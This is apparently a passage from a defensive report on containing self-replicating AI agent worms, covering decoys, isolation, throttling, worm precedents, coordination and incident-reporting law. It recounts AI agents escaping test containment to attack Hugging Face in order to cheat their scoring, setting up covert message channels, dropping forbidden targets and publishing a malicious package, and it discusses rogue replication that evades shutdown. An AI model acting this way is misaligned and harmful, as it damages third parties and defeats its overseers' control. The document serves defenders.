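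The software typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. Anything the attacker sends before that point reaches the real application. This is a bigger problem with a worm than with the single attacker in the experiment. The software assesses each visitor separately, so an attacker that changes its identity starts over. Every newly infected machine is also a new visitor, so every replica gets those first few requests. Sharing one list of confirmed attackers wouldn't help, because the new machine isn't on it yet. The experiment didn't compare the system with one that only blocks the same visitors, which would take fewer resources to run.

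Decoys are also used to delay agents. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* describes nine ways of drawing an agent into wasted work, tested on seven models in Amazon's cloud. Townsend (2026) reports in *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that they cut attack success by 91% in the best case and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

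A worm running on stolen hardware doesn't pay for computing, so any added computing cost is irrelevant, but a lower success rate would slow its spread. If every target had these traps and the worm's success rate fell by 91%, it would infect machines at 9% of its former rate, and its doubling time would increase from one day to 11 days. A defender who puts the traps only on decoys gains much less, roughly the hours each replica wastes there.

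None of these experiments involved a worm, and Air and colleagues tested their replicating agents without decoys, so any account of how a self-propagating agent would behave among decoys is still an inference.

### Objections to striking back

A decoy can also attack the agent. Mantis had a mode that led the agent to compromise the machine it was running on. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports a more direct approach by the security firm NebuSec, which built seven decoys against ARTEX. Six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's software container in 33 of 36 laboratory runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. The working traps used no planted instructions, so a model's growing resistance to such instructions would not have protected the agent. But the traps targeted one version of one framework, and David cautions that the laboratory figure is not a real-world success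 rate.

The main objection to traps that run code on the attacker's machine is that, with a self-propagating agent, the machine belongs to another victim. It could be a hospital's server, and code that halts the agent might halt something else. Many countries also make it a crime to run code on a computer without its owner's permission, and being attacked first does not give a defender that permission. Programs released to clean infected machines have the same problem. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues consider such traps not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

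Striking back would also be unlikely to end an outbreak. It affects one copy while the others continue, and an attacker who runs each task in a disposable container loses little.

Milder measures can also affect people and agents they weren't meant for, since an employee's approved AI agent or a tester the company hired may read the planted text. Defenders can limit the damage by putting such text only on decoys and by using it to prompt a harmless action, such as contacting a monitored address, and never a deletion or a shutdown.

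Within an organisation's own network, the legal objection mostly disappears because the organisation owns the attacking machine. But it doesn't need to fight the agent through a decoy there, since it can disconnect the machine.

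## Isolating infected machines and removing every copy

Defenders can disconnect one infected machine in seconds, but removing a worm takes much longer because its other copies keep spreading and can reinfect cleaned machines.

### How cleaning falls behind

A response team can clean only a certain number of machines a day, however many the worm has infected. Suppose 30 machines are infected and each infects an average of 0.35 others a day. By the end of the first day, an average of 40.5 machines will be infected. If the team then cleans 10, 30.5 remain, slightly more than at the start.

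| End of day | Still infected, cleaning 10 a day | Still infected, cleaning 12 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 28.5 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 26.5 |
| 3 | 32.1 | 23.7 |
| 4 | 33.3 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 35.0 | 15.1 |
| 6 | 37.2 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 40.2 | 0 |

Suppose 30 machines are infected and, without cleaning, the number grows by 35% a day. To reduce the number, a team must clean more than 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 machines a day. A team that cleans 10 a day never finishes, while one that cleans 12 a day finishes on the seventh day, after about 83 cleanings. If the faster team starts a day late, it faces 40.5 infected machines and would need to clean more than 14.2 a day, so it never finishes either.

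Isolation should come before cleaning. If the team disconnects all 30 machines first, there are no new infections, and even the slower team finishes cleaning in three days.

### The order of work

| Step | Reason for its place | Reason to change the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | A restart erases whatever the agent holds in memory | The worm doubles within hours |
| 2. Cut off the infected segment | This also contains copies that nobody has found | People's safety depends on machines in the segment |
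| 3. Isolate inference hosts | Light replicas elsewhere lose their model | The network has no segments to cut off |
| 4. Revoke exposed credentials | An active agent could steal the replacements | The agent holds a network-wide administrator password |
| 5. Rebuild machines | Other copies can no longer reinfect them during the work | An essential service has no spare machine |
| 6. Fix the way in | Each machine needs the fix before it reconnects | Many uninfected machines share the weakness |
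| 7. Watch for a return | Defenders may have missed a copy | Monitoring should already be running |

Before disconnecting a machine, defenders need to record only its current connections, which may lead to an inference host or to other infected machines. A firewall or switch can often provide this record within minutes. Copying the machine's memory takes longer, but it can wait until after the disconnection, provided nobody turns the machine off. In the example above, an hour's delay allows about 0.4 new infections, but it would allow 30 if the number of infected machines doubled every hour.

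Defenders should disconnect the whole network segment because detection can miss infected machines. If 30 machines are infected and defenders find 90% of them, three remain active and infect about one more machine a day. A flat network has no segments, so defenders have to choose between disconnecting machines one at a time and shutting down the whole network.

### Whether to strike inference hosts first

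Isolating inference hosts is not a reliable shortcut. Light replicas can't plan attacks without a model, but Guan and colleagues designed the Toronto replicas to switch to a surviving host, and they write that "disabling any subset of compromised hosts does not neutralize the worm."

If defenders isolate every inference host, the remaining replicas have nothing to query. But isolating only some of the hosts may achieve very little. The Toronto network had five GPU machines, and in the main runs the whole worm ran only about ten queries at once. The H100 in the earlier example handled 16 requests at once, so a single remaining host might be enough to keep a similar worm running at full speed.

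Defenders would therefore have to find all five. If they have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. They would also have to block outside connections, since the worm may have inference hosts elsewhere.

It usually makes more sense to cut off the network segment first, since this may also isolate inference hosts nobody has identified. Inference hosts should come first if there is only one, or if all the replicas query the same outside address, which a single firewall rule can block. Even disabling only some of the inference hosts could help the search, because light replicas would presumably start contacting the remaining ones. Nobody has tested this redirection against a defender, so its resilience and its usefulness for tracking the worm are uncertain.

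### Credentials, rebuilding and the way in

The Toronto replicas shared stolen passwords, so isolating the machine where one replica found a password does not stop the others from using that password. Defenders should assume that every password and key stored or used on an infected machine since its infection has been exposed, and replace them all from a machine they know is clean.

If the agent may have a password that works across the network, defenders should change it immediately, without waiting until the infected machines are isolated. NotPetya used such a credential to infect 55,000 Maersk computers in seven minutes. Defenders should change the password again after isolation, in case the agent captured the replacement.

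Rebuilding means erasing a machine and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy. Deleting the agent's known files is quicker but less reliable, because an agent with administrator rights could have changed anything on the machine. The Honeynet Project, which studies attacks, noted that several organisations reported reinfections after restarting machines they had cleaned of Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008.

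A backup made after the infection may contain the agent, and restoring a machine from an older one may bring back the weakness the agent used to get in. The machine therefore has to stay disconnected until someone has fixed that weakness. The agent may have used different weaknesses on different machines, so investigators have to find out how it entered each one, or at least each group of identically configured machines.

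### Automatic isolation or human approval

At night, a person may take six hours to approve an isolation. In that time, an infected machine in the example above would infect about 0.09 others on average, but if the worm doubled every hour, one infected machine would become 64. Waiting for human approval is therefore acceptable with a slow worm but not with one that spreads at the Palisade agent's fastest possible rate.

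Automatic isolation is worthwhile when

p × W > (1 − p) × F.

Here, p is the chance that a flagged machine is infected, W is the harm from leaving an infected machine connected until someone decides, and F is the harm from disconnecting a clean one. In the earlier example of one infected machine among 10,000, a single traffic signal produced about 100 false alarms, so W would have to be about 105 times F to justify isolating machines automatically. If two independent signals had to agree, W would only have to be about 1.1 times F.

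F varies widely. An office worker whose laptop is disconnected might lose an hour of work. A hospital might lose access to test results or patient monitors, and a factory might have to stop a production line that takes a day to restart.

IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports that the State Department quarantined a network in 2003 because of a worm called Welchia. The quarantine made the department's system for checking visa applicants unavailable for nine hours, and consular staff could not issue visas until they had checked the applicants. A spokeswoman said that the worm never infected the checking system and that the interruption was due solely to the security precautions.

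A hospital or factory should decide in advance which machines software may isolate without approval. Office laptops are good candidates. For machines that control treatment or production, someone who understands the consequences should be on call to decide. An attacker might set off alarms deliberately to make an organisation disconnect its own machines, so there should be a limit on how many machines the software can isolate before a person reviews them.

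Isolation can also be partial. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) describes a European internet provider that let quarantined customers reach 41 approved domains, including sites for security tools, webmail and banking. A hospital could similarly keep an infected device connected to the patient record system, though the agent could use that connection too.

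### Throttling connections

Throttling is a milder automatic step, because it delays suspicious connections before blocking any. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed limiting how quickly a machine can contact new addresses. Fast worms contact as many different machines as they can, while normal computers make fewer connections and often return to the same machines.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a throttle that remembers the last five addresses a machine contacted. Connections to those addresses go through immediately. Connections to other addresses join a queue, and the throttle releases one new address per second. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts. A worm that tries r new addresses a second adds about r − 1 to the queue each second, so the block comes after roughly 100 / (r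 − 1) seconds. For 20 addresses a second, that is 5.3 seconds, close to the measured 5.4.

| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm, fast | 20 | 5.4 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm, slow | 2 | 106 seconds | 104 |

*Virus Throttling* (2003), by Williamson, Twycross and colleagues, reports the result for the slow test worm and a two-month trial of the throttle with three users. In the trial, about 98% of more than 80,000 connections went through without delay. The longest delay was five seconds, and the users didn't notice any. Three users are too few to rule out problems elsewhere, but a false alarm that delays a connection by a few seconds is far easier to tolerate than a disconnection.

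A throttle protects other machines rather than the one it runs on, so throttling works best when nearly every machine has one. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in about 20 minutes without throttles and could not spread when every machine had one. Throttling half the machines barely slowed it. Twycross and Williamson report that with 12 machines throttled, Nimda had not infected the whole network after 70 minutes, but Williamson and colleagues report that it had done so within an hour.

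An AI agent could be too slow to trigger the throttle. The Toronto worm made one exploitation attempt every two and a half hours in each run. Its opening scan might trigger a block, but if it scanned one address per second, it would cover 254 addresses in just over four minutes without building up a queue.

Defenders could set a much lower limit for cameras and servers that rarely contact anything new. At one new address an hour, the same scan would take more than ten days. But an agent with a list of targets could still start on a new machine every hour, which is faster than the Toronto worm worked. Throttling can therefore slow scans and stop fast conventional worms, but it can't replace isolation. Like an egress filter, it should run on a separate device where possible, so that malware can't switch it off.

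### Blaster and Welchia

Some people have tried to remove a worm by releasing another. In August 2003, Blaster spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. Welchia appeared a week later and entered through the same flaw, but deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

The defensive worm Welchia did considerable damage. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that when many computers on one network downloaded the patch at the same time, the traffic could bring the network down. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy computers. Updated antivirus software had already protected that network from Blaster, so Welchia had nothing to remove there. The worm researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) wrote on a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should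 be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

That judgement still seems right. The owners of the affected networks could not test Welchia, schedule it or limit how much traffic it produced. A similar program would also be less effective against an AI agent, which doesn't depend on one flaw.

The Navy's caution contributed to the outbreak. The Navy had been testing the patch for a month and was preparing to install it that week. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the network, told Route Fifty he wished they had released it two days earlier. During an outbreak, defenders may have to install a fix on uninfected machines after only brief testing, while others are still isolating infected ones.

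### Restarting home devices

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai infected cameras, routers and similar devices, peaking at about 600,000 infections. Mirai normally ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it but left the device as vulnerable as before.

Hajime, another worm that targeted such devices, also disappeared after a restart, but "only until the next infection," according to Radware's *Hajime*. While running, it blocked four ports that other malware used, so a restart would presumably remove that protection too. Its author left a message claiming to be a "white hat" who was securing systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices*, although the worm also installed a backdoor.

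Çetin and colleagues studied how 220 of the European provider's customers dealt with Mirai. When the provider quarantined customers and told them about the infection, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days. Emails alone had no observable effect. In groups that received no notice, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared, probably because people restarted their devices, so quarantine improved the rate by 18 to 34 percentage points.

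The 92% applies only to infections the provider knew about. On a typical day, its data feed included about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' network telescope detected.

Only 5% of customers who had removed Mirai were infected again in the next five months, yet Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices in the researchers' laboratory within minutes. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the customers' low rate. Many customers had run antivirus software on a PC, which would not have protected a camera. Without knowing what kept the rate low, defenders can't assume it would be as low with another worm.

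A light replica on a camera might disappear after a restart. A full replica will probably store its weights on disk if it can, so a restart is much less likely to remove it. In either case, the owner should disconnect the device, reset it, and update its software or change its password before reconnecting it. A device with a flaw that nobody can fix needs replacing.

### How slowly Conficker declined

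Removing every copy from the internet can take years, even after attackers lose interest. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole records to track Conficker in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, even though an industry working group had cut them off from their controllers and the attackers had abandoned them.

Once the decline began, infections in the median country fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, infections halve in about a year and a half and fall by 99% in almost ten years. The yearly decline ranged from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

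Several countries had national centres that helped internet providers and customers clean up infections, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the decline in infections. Some providers may have considered the abandoned worm too minor to act on. Two North American providers said that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning their machines. The researchers consider automatic updates and unattended clean-up among the strongest tools because neither requires the owner to respond.

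A company can work much faster, since it can disconnect its own machines without persuading anyone. But attacks from outside are likely to continue long after its clean-up, because an AI agent with its own model could keep attacking even if its creator had abandoned it.

### When to declare a network clear

A lack of alarms isn't enough to declare a network clear. In the Toronto run with leaked credentials, the researchers overlooked one replica and it started a second wave. Defenders should require all of the following:

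- Every machine on the inventory has either passed a check or remains disconnected. This includes laptops that were away during the outbreak and machines that someone had turned off.
- The checks include evidence from outside each machine, such as network records and probes from another computer.
- Investigators know where each infection came from and how the agent got in. An infection without a known source may have come from a copy they haven't found.
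- Exposed passwords and keys no longer work, and any attempt to use one raises an alarm.
- Nobody can restore a backup made after the first infection without checking it for the agent.
- The network has gone through a long enough quiet period since defenders removed the last known copy.

The length of the quiet period depends on how fast a remaining copy would spread. If it infects b machines a day on average, the chance that it infects none in t days is about e^(−bt). That chance falls to 5% after 3 / b days, or about nine days when b is 0.35. If the response has reduced b to 0.05, the wait is 60 days. Better protection therefore makes a lack of new infections weaker evidence that every copy is gone, because a remaining copy could be attacking without success.

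Defenders can shorten the wait by also counting failed attacks and contact with decoys. If 5% of potential targets are decoys, a copy that picks targets at random has a 90% chance of contacting a decoy within 45 attempts, or 15 days at three targets a day. These estimates don't cover inactive copies, so the checks of individual machines have to be complete.

Reconnecting one segment at a time limits the damage if a copy has survived. If a copy appears, defenders should isolate its segment again, find out which check missed the copy, repeat that check on every machine, and restart the quiet period.

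## Coordinating the response between organisations and countries

A company can remove every copy from its own network and still be attacked from another organisation's machines. Suppose two companies have linked networks, and each infected machine infects an average of 0.8 others in its own company and 0.3 in the partner company before it is cleaned. In either company alone, the outbreak would die out, because each infection leads to fewer than one more. Across both, each infection leads to 1.1 more, so the outbreak grows by 10% with every generation of copies. If the companies shut off enough of the links between them to cut the 0.3 to 0.1, the total falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks in both.

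*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through a similar case with two classes of compromised AI agent. Neither class could sustain the spread by itself, but together they caused each infection to produce 1.092 new ones on average. Isolating agents and limiting what survives in their memory reduced that to 0.381. The inputs are invented, so the example shows only that the effect is possible.

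Many outside parties can each stop part of an agent that carries its own weights, but none can stop all of it alone, so defenders need to know what to ask of each one.

### What each outside party can do

| Party | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers and other network operators | Quarantine an infected customer, block an outside address | A view of traffic inside a customer's network |
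| Domain registries | Block a name or redirect it to a sinkhole | Any effect on copies that use numeric addresses |
| Cloud and GPU providers | Disconnect a rented machine, preserve its disk, check who pays for it | Routine knowledge of what customers run |
| Model hubs | Stop distributing a model, search download records | Control over copies that people have already downloaded |
| Device makers | Send a security update to all their devices | A way to reach devices that no longer take updates |
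| National response teams | Collect reports, warn likely victims, contact teams abroad | Knowledge of unreported infections and, usually, the power to disconnect anyone |
| Police | Seize servers, obtain records, make arrests | Powers outside their own country |
| AI laboratories | Analyse a captured copy, identify its model, give defenders access to stronger models | Logs of the agent's queries, or any way to switch it off |

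If infected machines are querying an inference host outside the network, the defender's most useful first call is to the company that hosts it. A cloud provider can disconnect a rented machine in minutes. The machine probably belongs to another victim, so the provider should preserve its disk and memory instead of deleting them. They may also contain the agent's instructions and the addresses of the replicas that queried it. Cloud providers generally don't inspect what their customers run, so whoever reports the problem needs to give them a specific address and time.

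Internet providers can identify and quarantine the customer behind an address, but they may not know about most infections, as the Mirai case showed. A company that finds attacks coming from home connections should therefore send the addresses to their providers, even if it has already blocked those addresses itself.

A model hub can check which machines downloaded the agent's model shortly after a known infection. Most downloads of a popular model are legitimate, so these records are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion. Device makers can protect the most machines with a single decision, since one automatic update can close a flaw on millions of devices. This helps least with cheap devices that receive no updates, where the problem is worst.

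The laboratory that made the model can't stop the copies, but it may know the model's weaknesses better than anyone. It or another laboratory can run a captured copy in isolation to learn which targets the agent tends to attack and where it gets stuck.

### Conficker and the race to register domains

The Conficker worm is a useful precedent because hundreds of people in competing companies and many countries worked together against it. To receive new code from the worm's author, every copy computed the same list of 250 domain names from that day's date and tried to contact them. The author had to register only one of them to reach the infected machines.

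Researchers worked out the algorithm from the worm's code, so they could compute each day's names in advance and register them first. They pointed the names at sinkholes, which are servers run by defenders. An infected machine that looked up one of the names then contacted a sinkhole instead of the worm author's server. The sinkhole recorded the machine's address and the time, which an internet provider could match to a customer.

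A sinkhole count is only a rough guide to the size of an outbreak. A company with 500 infected machines behind one public address may appear once, while a home computer whose address changes daily may appear seven times in a week.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the group that formed to fight the Conficker worm. The working group set up a mailing list in late January 2009, met in Atlanta a week later and announced itself on 12 February. By then it had registered every domain name the worm could contact over the next ten days. The worm had appeared 83 days before the announcement and had infected more than a million machines by the end of December 2008.

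The group depended on organisations with authority over domain names. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its registration fees for the first time. Chinese authorities agreed quickly to block the names under China's national domain. The group first ran six separate sinkholes, then moved their data to Georgia Tech, a university that competing companies accepted as neutral.

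Conficker's author responded with a new version that would compute 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. According to SecurityWeek, national registries generally have no formal relationship with ICANN and are often subject to local law. Some said they would need a court order to block a name that somebody already owned. Most cooperated anyway, and the group blocked every name on the first day.

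Each copy of the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single missed name would have reached about 1% of copies that day, whereas with the older versions it could have reached every copy. The group did miss two or three names in March, and nearly a million machines received the new version. That version could also get updates from other infected machines without using any domain. Its author installed more malware this way on 8 April, which blocking names did nothing to prevent.

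### What the group credits and regrets

Almost everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the working group had succeeded at its main task, preventing the botnet's author from controlling it. They credited ICANN and the registries above all, but also how quickly researchers analysed each version of the worm and the fact that many core members already knew and trusted one another.

Members of the Conficker Working Group most regretted the clean-up, which some called an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still infected, and the worm took years to decline. Members contacted internet providers through personal acquaintances because they had no formal system for doing so. One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the government did fund some of the malware research.

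Many members were volunteers who worked nights and weekends, and they burned out. Several wanted two or three paid staff to handle daily tasks and check the lists. The report recommends preparing for a long effort, agreeing early on who may use the sinkhole data, and setting up an official way to alert the government.

By March, the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was one of them. The danger of a leak is greater with an AI agent, because a copy on an infected mail server could itself read the response plan. Responders should coordinate by phone or on a separate system that shares no passwords with the affected networks.

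Conficker continued to spread while the group was blocking its domains. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. This was tolerable because the main danger was what its author might order the machines to do. A self-propagating AI agent needs no orders, so it could keep attacking despite an equally successful blockade.

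Sinkholes would still be useful if light replicas use a domain name to find their inference host. Redirecting that name would cut the replicas off from the model and give defenders a list of the replicas' addresses. It would not affect full replicas, or light ones that already have the host's IP address.

### WannaCry, Emotet and Shai-Hulud

On 12 May 2017, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins found an unregistered domain name in the code of the WannaCry worm and registered it for about ten dollars, intending to use it as a sinkhole. Each copy of the worm checked whether that domain answered, and stopped if it did. Registering the domain halted most of the spread, but it couldn't recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

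The protection worked only on machines that could reach the domain, so it failed on networks with strict egress filtering and on those whose administrators had blocked the domain as malicious. Before responders block an address in an agent's code, they should find out what the agent does when it gets no answer.

An AI agent would have such a check only if its maker included one, and the agent might remove it, as the Toronto agents removed some of their forbidden addresses.

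Criminals used Emotet to install other malware on hijacked Windows machines, which they controlled through a hierarchy of servers. In January 2021, police forces from eight countries, coordinated by Europol and the EU's judicial agency Eurojust, took over those servers. Infected machines then connected to police servers, and German police used this connection to send them a module that removed Emotet on 25 April.

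The operation worked because infected machines accepted software from whoever controlled the servers. Conficker's author had prevented this by having each copy check a digital signature, so the working group could count infected machines but could not send them a removal program. The maker of an AI agent could add the same check, and an agent that plans its own attacks may have no control server to seize.

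Removing malware remotely also needs legal authority over other people's machines, which police can obtain more easily than companies can. Unlike Welchia, the Emotet module didn't spread and went only to machines that were already infected. But the police had not caught everyone involved, and Emotet was back by November 2021.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software packages. It stole developers' publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of their other packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that contained known signs of the worm. It also announced stricter login rules and shorter-lived publishing credentials. A second wave in November still reached hundreds of packages.

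The registry was central here because every infected package had to pass through it. An agent that breaks into machines directly doesn't need a registry, but it might use one as another route. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access by mistake during a security test, published a malicious package on PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python, and that fifteen systems installed it. Defenders should therefore include registries on their contact lists even if the agent began by exploiting servers.

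| Case | Central point | Whether a decentralised AI agent has one |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | A daily list of domain names, the same for every copy | Only if copies look up names to find a model or updates |
| WannaCry | A domain that every copy checked | Only if its maker added a check and the agent keeps it |
| Emotet | Control servers whose software every copy accepted | Not necessarily |
| Shai-Hulud | The npm registry | Only while it spreads through packages |

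An agent may still depend on a central point for a while. In the main Toronto runs, every query went through the first infected machine. A worm that has just entered an office without GPUs may depend on a single outside inference host, and copies that download their weights depend on a public hub. Defenders are most likely to find such a point early in an outbreak, before the agent has acquired hosts of its own.

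### How OpenAI and Hugging Face found each other

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model hub Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them to test the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model, and they were supposed to have no internet access. This is a rare documented case of a victim investigating an AI attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. The agents did not copy their own weights to other machines, so it was not an outbreak of a self-propagating agent.

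*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on what the agents did in the incident and why. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it, whereas Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions.

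METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The dates for Hugging Face's actions come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags scanning by test agents. Staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the package server, and takes it offline. |
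| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it. It has also told the police. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its test agents. |
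| 20 July | The two companies compare findings and realise that OpenAI's agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. Either way, it took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's machines to identify the source. A worm that doubled every day would have grown from one machine to 512 in that time if it didn't run out of targets.

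A routine request linked the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its own investigators knew the intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had only part of the evidence, but these few details were enough to show that they were investigating the same incident.

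Organisations under attack should share specific details of the attack early, including server names, account names, times, and identifiers of stolen credentials (but not the credentials themselves). A general announcement that AI agents have broken in gives other victims nothing to search for. National response teams are well placed to compare the details when victims don't know about one another.

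Some of the evidence from the attack on Hugging Face was on a third company's platform. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face timeline, which reports that the agents staged the attack from a rented machine belonging to someone else. Hugging Face recovered logs from there and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. A worm could scatter such logs over hundreds of victims' machines, and many victims might erase them in a hurry to rebuild.

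Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence inside the organisation. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted defenders. Other organisations would do better to request such access in advance.

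### A vendor could still stop these models

OpenAI owned the hardware and the weights and was running the tests, so it could end the activity once it understood what was happening. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 file stores that the agents had used for messages. It then shut down the research models and locked away their weights. A developer could take none of these steps against an open-weight agent running on strangers' machines.

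Even with that control, the shutdown took more than a week. OpenAI reports that it had shut down the workloads of the affected model family by 23 July and stopped all training and inference for the main research model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had found later. If OpenAI needed that long to find every running version on its own systems, people searching other organisations' networks for copies would probably take much longer.

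Hugging Face, on the other hand, stopped the activity on its own systems before it was in contact with the vendor, according to OpenAI's statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). This is encouraging for victims who have no vendor to call, but the attack may have been losing strength anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine.

A decentralised group of agents can also create a central point for itself, as these agents did with their message system. OpenAI took the first system offline on 5 July, but by 8 July agents had found another way to exchange messages through the same kind of server. Removing a shared channel may slow a group of agents for a few days, but defenders who read it first could learn which machines and credentials the agents hold.

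Vendors have records that could reveal incidents the victims missed, though no such records would exist for a self-propagating agent. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its models' test runs and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a set of records the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, found no other cases as severe, and notified everyone affected.

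### Laws that require a report

Most of the new AI laws put duties on the developers of large models. They fit an agent with no known developer badly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

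Models small enough to travel with a worm will often fall below the thresholds in these laws. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 27 billion weights, trained on 36 trillion tokens, would take

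6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a seventeenth of California's threshold and a little over half of the EU's. Even if the model were larger, its developer might not have built the worm and might know nothing about the attack.

One provision of California's law doesn't depend on finding the developer. It directs the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. But the definition mainly covers incidents that involve frontier models and cause death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a worm that only steals passwords from a few hundred companies might not qualify.

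Ordinary cybersecurity laws cover such an agent much better, because they put the duty on the victim and apply whoever the attacker is.

- In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. If the incident affects several member states, the national authorities should inform one another. The Cyber Resilience Act adds a 24-hour limit for makers of connected products who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one.
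- In the United States, a 2022 law known as CIRCIA sets a 72-hour limit for critical infrastructure, but the duty depends on a final rule from the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Organisations can report to CISA voluntarily in any case.
- In China, rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and most other network operators four hours.

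A small company or a household with infected cameras may have no duty to report under any of these rules, so official counts will be too low. The deadlines are also slow for this purpose, since a worm that doubles daily grows eightfold in 72 hours. Defenders should send technical details to their response team as soon as they have them and treat the legal deadline as the latest time for a formal report.

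Reports to a national authority may not reach victims in another country. During the Conficker outbreak, China blocked the worm's domains promptly but kept its sinkhole data, and sharing that data with the United States caused disputes. Governments could agree in advance to exchange a narrow set of facts that reveal little about their own networks, such as the addresses of infected machines and the signs of a captured copy.

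Criminal law is also hard to apply to an agent that nobody can trace. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. Intent would be one obstacle to such a charge. If the agent's origin were unknown, the police would first have to find somebody to charge, and an arrest would not stop the agent's copies.

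### Whether authorities could shut it down everywhere

Governments would need to know what they were dealing with before taking drastic measures. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack. The players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, set about a week later. Attribution was a key need because it shaped how they dealt with other countries. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company.

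METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers agents that earn money, for instance through fraud, and use it to obtain hardware. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale. It also argued that authorities would struggle to shut them down, because the agents could spread over many small, hidden groups of machines, and shutting down a few groups would leave the rest running.

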